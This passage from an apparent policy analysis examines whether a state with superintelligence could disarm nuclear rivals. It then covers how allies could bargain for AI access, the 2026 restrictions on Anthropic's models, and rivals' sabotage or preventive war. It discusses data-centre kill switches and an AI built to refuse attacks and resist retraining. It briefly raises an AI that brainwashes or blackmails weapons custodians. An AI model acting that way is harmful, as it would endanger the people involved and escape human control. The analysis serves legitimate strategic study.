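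Decoys also raise the cost of defence. If each warhead travels with nine decoys that the defender cannot tell apart from it, a defender who fires ten interceptors at each object needs 100 per warhead. Pimpale supposes, for illustration, that a missile costs $1 million and that AI cuts the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000. At 100 interceptors per warhead, stopping a $1 million missile that carries one warhead would still cost $10 million. The leader would also need AI that could recognise the decoys, and the other side would be careful not to let the leader study them in advance.

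A first strike would reduce the number of warheads that the defence has to stop. If it destroyed 990 of 1,000 warheads, a defence with a 99 percent chance of stopping each warhead would have a 90 percent chance of stopping all ten that remained. The attacker would still have a one in ten chance of losing at least one city. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, and if one survived with a full load, the same defence would have only a 13 percent chance of stopping them all.

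### Fearon's reply

Fearon thinks neither a disarming strike nor a perfect defence is likely, even for a state with superintelligence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, missile trucks, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them against the real target. An AI might estimate a 99 percent chance of success, but the president would have no good way to check that number before risking the country's cities on it.

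The defender also has many possible responses, most of which do not require AGI. It can disconnect its command systems from other networks more thoroughly and print its codes on paper. It can hide roads under netting, drive its launchers faster or build dummy ones. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that missile submarines could patrol Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could follow them.

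Some of the other options would frighten the defender's own citizens. Goldstein and Salib point out that governments could let more people order a launch, or build systems that launch automatically unless someone regularly intervenes to prevent it. A weak state could threaten to detonate a large stockpile on its own territory, in the hope that the smoke would chill the planet, and no missile defence could stop that. All of these measures would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

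Nuclear weapons can also be delivered without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range, autonomous, nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon adds that a country could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, perhaps by the routes that drug smugglers use. Ukraine showed in 2025 that a country can sneak weapons past a powerful enemy when it launched drones at Russian airfields from trucks hidden deep inside Russia.

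Smuggled bombs are a less reliable deterrent than Fearon suggests. The enemy has to know that the bombs exist without knowing where they are, and discovering one could start the war they were meant to prevent. But an attacker could not easily be sure of finding every bomb, and Fearon doubts that anything short of near-universal mind control could guarantee it. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons.

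He concludes that a state with AGI still could not take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed state. He makes an exception for marginal territory that its owner would not risk a nuclear war to keep.

### Complexity and deception

Edward Geist, a co-author of the RAND report on future warfare, makes a stronger claim in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. According to Fearon's summary, Geist argues that some of the calculations needed for a disarming strike may be physically impossible for any computer.

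To follow missile trucks, an attacker has to work out which sightings are of the same truck. With 20 trucks and two satellite passes, a computer can find the best match quickly. With three passes, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ possible combinations and the problem becomes NP-hard, so when there are many sightings a computer may find only an approximate answer. That may be good enough for bombing a column of tanks, but a disarming strike may fail if it misses a single truck.

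Missing information would limit an AI's search for mobile missile launchers more than slow calculation would. A launcher truck can change tunnels undetected under thick cloud, and its commander can choose the next tunnel by tossing a coin, which an AI could not predict.

Decoys could protect submarines as well as trucks. The Modern War Institute suggests using underwater drones to imitate the sound and movement of a missile submarine. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could also hide an attacker's preparations for a strike until it was too late to respond. Winter-Levy agrees with Geist that the technical problems are very hard, but he is not sure they would be impossible for extremely advanced AI to solve.

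### The search for submarines

Nuclear weapons are hardest to find when they are on submarines. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they occasionally collide. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) reviews the technologies that people expect to expose them, including quantum sensors, satellites and new acoustic methods, according to the Belfer Center's summary. Sanchez found that only AI analysis of passive sonar, which listens without giving off sound, could improve detection, and only gradually. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

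Sanchez's findings suggest that the satellites in Pimpale's plan would contribute little. Pimpale argues that radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine and that certain lasers can detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface. But the lasers on seabed-mapping aircraft rarely reach deeper than about 70 metres, even in clear water, and a satellite would have to work from hundreds of kilometres up. Pimpale himself says that only underwater drones could follow submarines consistently. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* raises the same concern about drones and warns that countries with vulnerable submarines might be less willing to cut their other nuclear forces.

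In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, because new sensors and drones are easier to use near home than across an ocean. A defender can therefore use them to guard its submarines before a distant enemy can use them to hunt. China and Russia keep their submarines in nearby seas protected by aircraft, ships and mines, while American submarines patrol the Atlantic and Pacific and usually rely on staying hidden. If China led in AI, it would have to search tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. If the United States led, it would have a smaller area to search but would have to fight through the defences around it.

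The United States would also need its allies to search for missile submarines. Chinese and Russian submarines leave from ports close to allied territory, where American and allied forces can watch for them. During the Cold War, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because many had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Without allies, the United States would lose some of its best places to listen for submarines, and might find it harder to disarm its rivals.

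### How large a gap each side assumes

These writers imagine very different leads. Aschenbrenner's leader completes decades of military research and builds robot factories while its rival's forces stay much the same. Pimpale expects the leader's hardware costs to fall about tenfold while the rival's stay the same. Stefanick assumes that sensors and data processing improve at about the same time on both sides, and Sanchez judges technologies that people can already describe. These last two forecasts are therefore of little use for predicting what would happen if one country suddenly had a superintelligence and the others did not.

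Fearon says his argument covers superintelligence, but it works best if the defender notices the threat and has time to respond. Winter-Levy asks whether the leader can turn better AI into weapons faster than other countries can adapt. Rivals would see thousands of new satellites or interceptors going up, but they might not notice the leader using AI to find their launchers in intelligence it had already collected. The United States already has enough warheads to attack any launchers it found this way.

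A lead of a year or two is unlikely to produce a reliable disarming strike if factories double their output only once a year. The leader could not build the sensors and interceptors quickly enough, and its rivals could buy a lot of netting in that time. If factories doubled their output every month, or if AI found an entirely new way to disable rivals' nuclear weapons, today's evidence would be a poor basis for predicting the outcome.

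### The allies' own deterrents

Britain has about 225 nuclear warheads and France about 290. Each normally keeps at least one missile submarine at sea, and France also has nuclear-armed aircraft. If only one British submarine is on patrol, an attacker has to find that one and hit the others in port. If the attacker had an independent 95 percent chance of finding each submarine at sea, it would have a 95 percent chance of finding a single submarine but only a 66 percent chance of finding all eight in a larger force. A superintelligent state could therefore disarm a small nuclear power well before it could disarm a large one.

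British nuclear weapons would be a particularly awkward deterrent against the United States. Britain makes its own warheads and can launch its weapons without American permission, but its missiles come from a shared pool that the United States maintains in Georgia. If the United States ended that arrangement, the missiles already on British submarines would probably work for some years, but Britain would eventually have to replace them. France, by contrast, builds and maintains its own missiles.

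Japan, South Korea and Germany have no nuclear weapons and depend on an American promise to protect them. Such promises are hard to believe completely, because keeping one could lead to the destruction of American cities. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, since the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat credible. If the United States no longer needed allied bases or chips, it would have less reason to risk its cities. But good missile defences would reduce that risk, which might make the promise easier to keep.

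European governments were already discussing alternatives in 2025. In February Friedrich Merz, soon to become Germany's chancellor, called for talks with Britain and France about whether their weapons could also protect Germany. In March President Emmanuel Macron offered to open a debate on extending French protection, and Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that his country should consider options involving nuclear weapons. In July Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces and that both would respond to any extreme threat to Europe.

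Britain also deepened its nuclear cooperation with the United States. In June 2025 it announced that it would buy 12 F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear mission, which gave the British air force a nuclear role again. In that mission, allied pilots would drop American bombs, but only if the United States released them.

By February 2026, Merz was talking confidentially with Macron about European deterrence. In March Macron said France would build more warheads and let European partners, including Germany and Poland, take part in its nuclear exercises. French nuclear-armed aircraft might also spend time in allied countries, but only the French president could order a nuclear strike. Germany's neighbours would therefore have to believe that France would risk an attack on Paris to defend them, and they already doubt whether the United States would take a similar risk.

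The debate in Asia is more about countries building their own nuclear weapons, because no other friendly nuclear power in the region could replace the United States. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, about three quarters of South Koreans said they wanted their country to have its own bomb. President Lee Jae-myung opposes the idea. In November 2025 the United States agreed to support South Korean plans for nuclear-powered submarines and for a process that could lead to civilian uranium enrichment. The submarines would carry conventional weapons, but enrichment could eventually reduce the time South Korea would need to build a bomb.

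An official in the Japanese prime minister's office told reporters in December 2025 that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The government responded by reaffirming its policy of not making nuclear weapons, owning them or allowing them into the country. Weeks earlier, Japanese media had reported that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi was considering relaxing the ban on bringing in American nuclear weapons.

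### Would abandoned allies build the bomb?

After President Richard Nixon withdrew an American division in 1971, South Korea secretly began work on nuclear weapons, and it stopped only under heavy American pressure. The United States could apply that pressure because South Korea still wanted its protection. If the United States abandoned its allies completely, it would have to rely on sanctions, sabotage or force to stop them from building nuclear weapons.

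Japan has the most material. It holds about 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium in the country, enough for more than 1,000 bombs at the 8 kilograms per bomb that international inspectors use as a guide. The plutonium comes from power reactors and is harder to use than what weapons programmes normally make, but Japanese engineers could probably build bombs with it. AI could also help new nuclear states design weapons, and Fearon considers that kind of proliferation a more serious danger than the collapse of deterrence between great powers.

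A country would remain vulnerable for some time after building its first bomb. North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006 but did not test a missile that could reach the United States until 2017. Japan or South Korea could move faster, since both have advanced industries and South Korea already makes submarines that can launch conventional ballistic missiles. They would still need years to build enough weapons, hide them and train crews. A nuclear programme started only after the United States had achieved overwhelming military power might not survive long enough to deter it.

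Treaties and domestic opposition would also make it harder for these countries to acquire nuclear weapons. Germany promised in the 1990 treaty on its reunification not to have them, and opposition to them remains strong in Germany and Japan. All three countries belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets members leave with three months' notice. A country that left could face sanctions or an attack by a frightened neighbour before its weapons were ready.

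New nuclear states are most likely to emerge if the United States gradually withdraws from its alliances before it has a decisive lead, because its allies would then have both a reason to build weapons and time to finish them. The United States could not safely ignore these new arsenals later. An American government that wanted to dominate the world might therefore do better to keep promising to defend Japan and South Korea, even if it no longer needed anything else from them.

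### What a dominant state could still do

A leader that could not disarm its rivals might still achieve subnuclear dominance. Goldstein and Salib expect it to win proxy wars, in which nuclear powers fight through smaller countries or support opposite sides without attacking each other's homelands. They think that if the United States lost the race to AGI, it would no longer be able to police the world but could still defend its own territory.

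| Opponent | Defeating its forces | Coercing its government | Ruling the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a secure nuclear deterrent | Only in limited fighting away from its vital territory | On lesser matters, but rarely on its survival or territory | No |
| Has no weapons but a nuclear-armed protector | Possible if the protector decides the stakes are too low | Often, through threats that fall short of war | Very risky while the protector's promise is credible |
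| Has neither | Yes | Usually | Only with enough robots, soldiers or local help to occupy it |

The eight nuclear-armed countries other than the United States have about two-fifths of the world's people, mostly in China and India. Some of their weapons could not survive an attack, and some, such as Pakistan's missiles, cannot reach the American mainland. But even if only Russia and China kept secure deterrents, the United States could not achieve complete world domination in Bostrom's sense. If China were the leader, the American and Russian arsenals would limit it in the same way.

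## How allies and rivals could respond before the lead is complete

A country without a secure nuclear deterrent would have little to bargain with once another state had a decisive military lead, so its government would have to act before then. Allies could demand guarantees while the leader still needed their help, and rivals could try to stop the leader's AI project. Both would have to act on a forecast, because it might be too late once they could see the new weapons.

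### The timing problem

Suppose an ally can do 30 units of harm to the leader today by withholding chips and closing its bases. After the leap, when the leader has superintelligence and factories to match, the same actions would do only 2 units of harm. The leader promises to keep sharing its best AI, but keeping that promise after the leap would lose it 10 units of advantage. The leader keeps the promise today because breaking it would bring 30 units of harm. After the leap, breaking it would leave the leader 8 units better off, since it would avoid the loss of 10 and suffer only 2. Threats alone therefore enforce a promise only if keeping it after the leap would harm the leader by less than 2 units.

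The leader might keep its word for other reasons, such as law, habit or its reputation with other countries. Its promises might also become easier to keep, because a country that produced most of the world's output could share last year's AI with Britain and lose little.

An ally can use its 30 to demand immediate benefits. It can also demand arrangements that would still hurt the leader later, or that remove the leader's control over the decision. But its threats have limits even today. An ally that stops selling chips loses the income, and if several allies can supply the same thing, the leader needs to satisfy only some of them.

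Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains how it can lead two states to fight even though both know war is wasteful. Suppose they are dividing something worth 10 a year for ten years. If the declining state fights now, it has an even chance of winning all of it but loses 20 in the fighting either way, so war is worth 30 to it. The rising state offers it the whole 10 this year. If the declining state expects to be helpless from next year, 10 is all it will ever get, so it does better to fight. If it will still have an even chance next year, fighting then will be worth 25, and the rising state will have to leave it at least that much. Waiting is then worth at least 35, so the declining state has no reason to fight now.

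The danger therefore depends on how much power shifts before the two sides can bargain again. Robert Powell, another political scientist, later showed that large, rapid shifts create this danger in a wide range of such cases. The two sides can make many small bargains while a lead grows over decades, but they may have time for only one if it grows within months.

### Allied access to restricted models in 2026

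In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It considered the model too dangerous to release publicly, so it gave access only to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). The company then proposed adding about 70 more. The White House objected on security grounds, and some officials worried that serving so many users would leave too little computing power for the government, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*.

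In *Cut Off*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expects it to become normal for American security agencies to get each new frontier model first, followed by trusted defenders and vetted firms, while everyone else waits for months. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to sell to one more customer, he explains, but every answer from a frontier model uses scarce chips, so giving one country access leaves less for another. Older capabilities get cheaper each year, but the newest ones have become more expensive. Developers also want to stop competitors from training cheaper models on their models' answers. Once the American government controls access for security reasons, Leicht expects it to use that control in unrelated disputes.

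In June the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy (The News International, *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?*, 2026). Anthropic complied by taking both models offline for everyone. They stayed unavailable for 18 days (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some approved organisations (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). The government had cleared both models by 1 July (Ticong, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*, 2026).

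In an interview with 80,000 Hours during the shutdown, Leicht called the Fable episode a red herring for allies worried about equal treatment, because Americans had no access either. Americans did lose access, but the order was aimed at foreigners. The episode shows that the government can cut allies off with almost no warning, though eighteen days is too short to show that Washington would abandon them. The Commerce Department kept the power to cut them off again, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

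The European response was mild. In late June, with the restrictions still in place, the European Union and several European governments signed Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. A European Commission spokesman said the EU looked forward to more talks with Anthropic about Mythos. If the timing argument is correct, Europe was offering its cooperation when it could have demanded a lot in return.

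American policy may also change without foreign pressure. Two people told CNBC that the administration began choosing in July which organisations could use the newest models, although a White House official denied that it approves releases (ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). In November the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan said Washington should not have withheld Mythos from its Five Eyes partners and should give Australia priority access, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*.

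### Davidson's plan

Tom Davidson's plan for middle powers, published by Forethought, has two parts. These countries should keep as much economic and military leverage as they can during the intelligence explosion, then use it to make sure that superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China crush them. He thinks either part could be enough by itself, and he advises middle powers against trying to catch up by building their own frontier models.

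**Chips for access.** Countries that supply chips or chip-making machines would demand access to AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. An ally could partly enforce this bargain by stopping the next shipment if the United States stops sharing. It would also benefit at once, since it could use the AI to build factories and improve its defences. But chips already delivered keep working, so the ally loses its leverage once the United States has enough of them or can make its own. Davidson also suggests investing in AI companies in return for guarantees, but a company cannot honour a guarantee that its government forbids.

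**Hosting data centres.** Leicht proposes that a country offer an AI company a site and cheap electricity in exchange for guaranteed access to its best models. A company that broke the contract would lose its power supply and much of its investment, so it would have a reason to lobby Washington on the host's behalf. Leicht prefers such contracts to agreements with the American government, which tends to bring other disputes into negotiations. In December 2025, for example, a technology deal between Britain and the United States ran into trouble when the Americans brought up food safety standards.

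One obstacle is speed, because Leicht thinks a host would need a large data centre running within about two years. He concedes that countries would also have to meet shared security standards to get access to the most restricted models. Washington also claims control over some chips after they leave the country. Under a rule that took effect in November 2026, a foreign data centre needs an American licence if it begins selling large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). A host's leverage also shrinks as the leader builds more at home. If an ally hosts 10 percent of the leader's chips and the leader quadruples the number elsewhere, the ally's share falls below 3 percent.

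Davidson thinks allies could rely more on American promises if they had a credible alternative, and China is the only other country with frontier AI. Allies could threaten to sell chips and chip-making machines to China instead of the United States, though Davidson admits that this is far outside normal politics.

Chinese models could already replace much of the AI that allies use. ORF Middle East, a think tank, considers Chinese open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, good enough for most business tasks. But Barczentewicz, in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, estimates that one of the best is five to six months behind the strongest American models. That gap matters more to a government defending its networks against the best hacking AI than to a company using AI for accounting. Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, adds that China's government is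 tightening its control over frontier models.

A larger problem is that China, too, could break its promises after a leap. Supplying China would also make a Chinese lead more likely, which would be especially dangerous for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The United States might therefore doubt that these countries would carry out a threat to supply it. The Netherlands could make the threat more believably because it is farther from China.

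**The United States and its allies could agree on ways to disable American data centres.** Davidson calls these kill switches and credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the United States withdrew access after building superintelligence, its allies could use them to destroy the data centres. In the earlier example, suppose a switch has an even chance of working and the leader would lose 40 if it did. The switch adds 20 to the leader's expected loss from breaking a promise, so threats can now enforce promises that the leader would lose up to 22 by keeping. If superintelligence cuts the switch's chance of success to one in ten, the limit falls to 6.

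That chance depends on engineering and on whether the ally would dare to destroy American data centres once the United States had become far stronger than it. The United States could also build secret data centres without switches, and a rival or a criminal might find out how to trigger the existing ones. An American president would have to accept the switches and their risks while the country still felt threatened by China, which seems unlikely unless the allies' chips were indispensable.

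**Superintelligence that refuses to attack.** The United States' AI would never help it attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty, though the country could still grow as rich as it liked. This is the only part of the plan that would not depend on the allies' strength after the leap. Davidson thinks Americans might accept this restriction because they would give up little that they value.

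Davidson himself raises the main objection, which is that a binding arrangement would have to survive every attempt to undo it, including retraining the AI, building a new one, changing the law or sending troops to the data centres. Americans would have to permanently give up part of their political and military power to a machine. Inspecting how the AI was trained would not be enough, because allies would need to know who would win if the government fought its own AI. Davidson expects any realistic version to transfer control gradually, so the allies would need some other protection until the transfer was complete. They could start with smaller requests, such as published rules for the AI that the American government uses and military AI that obeys international law.

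Leicht agrees that allies should bargain early, but he wants them to move closer to the United States. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery* he warns that countries which shut out American AI will fall steadily behind and have less and less to trade. He thinks some could get access in exchange for what they already offer, such as military bases or key exports. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), he and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, also urge middle powers to compete at using AI in their governments and economies. But Leicht admits that a place in the supply chain lasts only until somebody invents a way around it.

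Allies could instead build a frontier model together. Leicht estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, which a large group of rich democracies could afford. He doubts that any finance ministry would pay its share today, and the project would be open to American pressure throughout. The lead could also be complete before the four years are up.

### Why other states might not balance

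States balance against a stronger power when they build up their own forces or form an alliance to restrain it. Few did so against the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), the political scientist William Wohlforth explained this by the size of the American lead. Other states will form a coalition against a state that is slightly ahead because they could win, but opposing one that is far ahead in wealth, technology and military power is expensive and hopeless. Geography also helped the United States, because a country in Europe or Asia that armed itself against the distant Americans would alarm its own neighbours first.

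Wohlforth was describing a lead that already existed, but a country on its way to superintelligence would first pass through a period in which a coalition could still restrain it. Suppose the leader has a strength of 60 and three other states have 30 each. Their combined strength of 90 is enough. But if they need 18 months to combine their forces and the leader's strength doubles every 12 months, it will have reached about 170 by the time they are ready. Each state would then do better to negotiate its own terms with the leader.

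Withholding chips could work faster than combining armies, because only a few governments control the key suppliers and each could stop exports within days. These governments would still have to agree that the danger was real, and they would start losing money immediately while the benefits remained speculative.

The political scientist Stephen Walt argues in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, and that how threatening a state is depends on its distance, ability to attack and apparent intentions as well as its strength. This explains why Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States in the Cold War even though it was stronger than the Soviet Union. The Soviet army was nearer, and they feared Soviet intentions more.

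By Walt's reasoning, American allies might accept an American lead that would alarm them if it were Chinese. China is close to many of the countries it might threaten and has territorial disputes with several. Its neighbours would probably react to a Chinese lead sooner than American allies would to an American one, and most would look to the United States for help. But long-range drones and cyber weapons would make America's distance from its allies less reassuring. A lead that grows within months also gives allies little time to learn how the leading country will behave, and one president's behaviour may be a poor guide to the next's.

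If Wohlforth is right, the leader should become too strong to resist as quickly as it can, whereas Walt's theory suggests it should reassure other countries along the way. The Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance", and statements like that could alarm other countries well before the United States is too strong for them to resist.

So far, most allies have responded with limited refusals, such as those over bases in 2026, and have kept their alliances. This fits both theories and is a poor guide to what allies would do if they came to believe an intelligence explosion was under way.

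### Sabotage and preventive war

China has less American support to lose than an ally does, and it could try to damage the project directly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that great powers could deter one another with the threat of sabotage, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this doctrine, a state would not seek a strategic monopoly because it would expect its rivals to disable its AI projects. The methods range from covertly spoiling a training run to destroying data centres.

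In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that the proposal's threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They add that neither government would know enough about the other's progress to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone struck could also prevent the strike. Both sides would be watching for the decisive moment, and either might start a war by mistake. Mazarr restates this case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

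The argument that a rival would have to hit hundreds of targets is strongest against a plan to stop AI development for good. A rival that wanted only a delay could hit fewer sites, since much of the leader's computing power is in a few large data centres. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies to critics that cyber forces routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology, and that sabotaging a bid for dominance is self-defence. These points make hacking seem likely but do much less to make missile strikes believable. A government that feared hacking could also disconnect or duplicate its most important systems.

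Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy gives rough numbers for the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay the American project by at least six months, using actions that could range from cyberattacks to nuclear explosions high above the United States. He gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen.

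Delaney describes the 25 percent as the chance that these threats and attacks slow AI by at least six months. But his own figures imply a 42 percent chance of that delay, because his second step already assumes it, whether or not the Americans then back down. Though these figures are guesses, a six-month delay could erase a short lead.

The speed of AI progress affects whether a rival would attack before the lead is complete. If AI improves slowly, China can hope to copy American advances and has less reason to attack. If it improves very fast, China may not notice in time to act. Delaney thinks an intelligence explosion lasting months to years would give China both a reason and an opportunity to attack.

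In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall and his co-authors note that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that Germany chose war in 1914 because its leaders expected Russia to overtake it. AI adds to the danger of such a war because outsiders cannot count it as they can count missiles, so the two sides may disagree about who is stronger, and both may expect to win.

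Rendall and his co-authors also give reasons to doubt that rivals would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives, an attack might not destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless. The history of nuclear programmes supports these doubts. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, which had no nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. Still, Rendall and his co-authors think governments might take the risk if they could see an intelligence explosion happening, just as the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

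Mazarr would rather make an attack unnecessary. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so he thinks no single moment will allow one country to dominate. He proposes that the United States and China keep their own AI competitive, protect their infrastructure well enough to survive an attack and retaliate, and promise not to attack each other's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry harder to disrupt.

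Mazarr's plan works best if he is right that progress will be gradual, but in that case there may be no dominance to prevent. If one country suddenly leaped ahead, its earlier promise of restraint would have the same weakness as a promise to an ally. Delaney doubts that anything the United States says beforehand could bind it once foreign pressure no longer worked. A rival would be safer if it could still retaliate than if it had only a promise.

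### Whether the leader needs allies most during this period

A delay hurts the leader most while its lead is short. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China, and losing allied chips slows its AI research by a quarter for two years. It loses six months of progress. If the allies sell those chips to China and speed up Chinese research by 15 percent, China gains between three and four months, which is enough to erase the rest of the American lead. The figures are invented, but they show why Davidson thinks allies have real bargaining power before superintelligence.

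Allies could also help protect the project by hosting data centres. Data centres spread across several countries would be harder to disable in one attack, and a rival that bombed them would be at war with all the hosts. But a site in Japan or South Korea is within range of far more Chinese missiles than one in Texas, and every additional site gives spies another place to steal the model. A leading state worried mainly about theft might keep its best AI at home and accept slower progress.

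Even after building superintelligence, the leader would need allied supplies until its own factories could replace them. Suppose an ally's leverage halves whenever the leader's industrial output doubles. Leverage would then take almost four years to fall from 30 to 2 if output doubled every year, but less than four months if it doubled every month.

In the slower case, the ally could renegotiate several times after the leap and might secure some protection each time, while in the faster case it would have to get everything it needed beforehand. The slower case is more likely, so allies would probably keep some leverage for a few years after superintelligence. But they could not count on that leverage, because the leader could use those years to stockpile allies' products, and its AI might find a substitute for a particular ally's product much sooner.

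China would have less to fear from losing its partners, since it relies on few of them for bases or advanced technology. It would depend more on American allies. While it was still building its lead, it would need them to stay out of any attempt to sabotage its data centres or cut off its imports of oil and ore. A Chinese government that wanted to dominate later might therefore offer Japan, South Korea and Europe generous terms for staying neutral, but they would have just as much reason to doubt that it would honour those terms afterwards.
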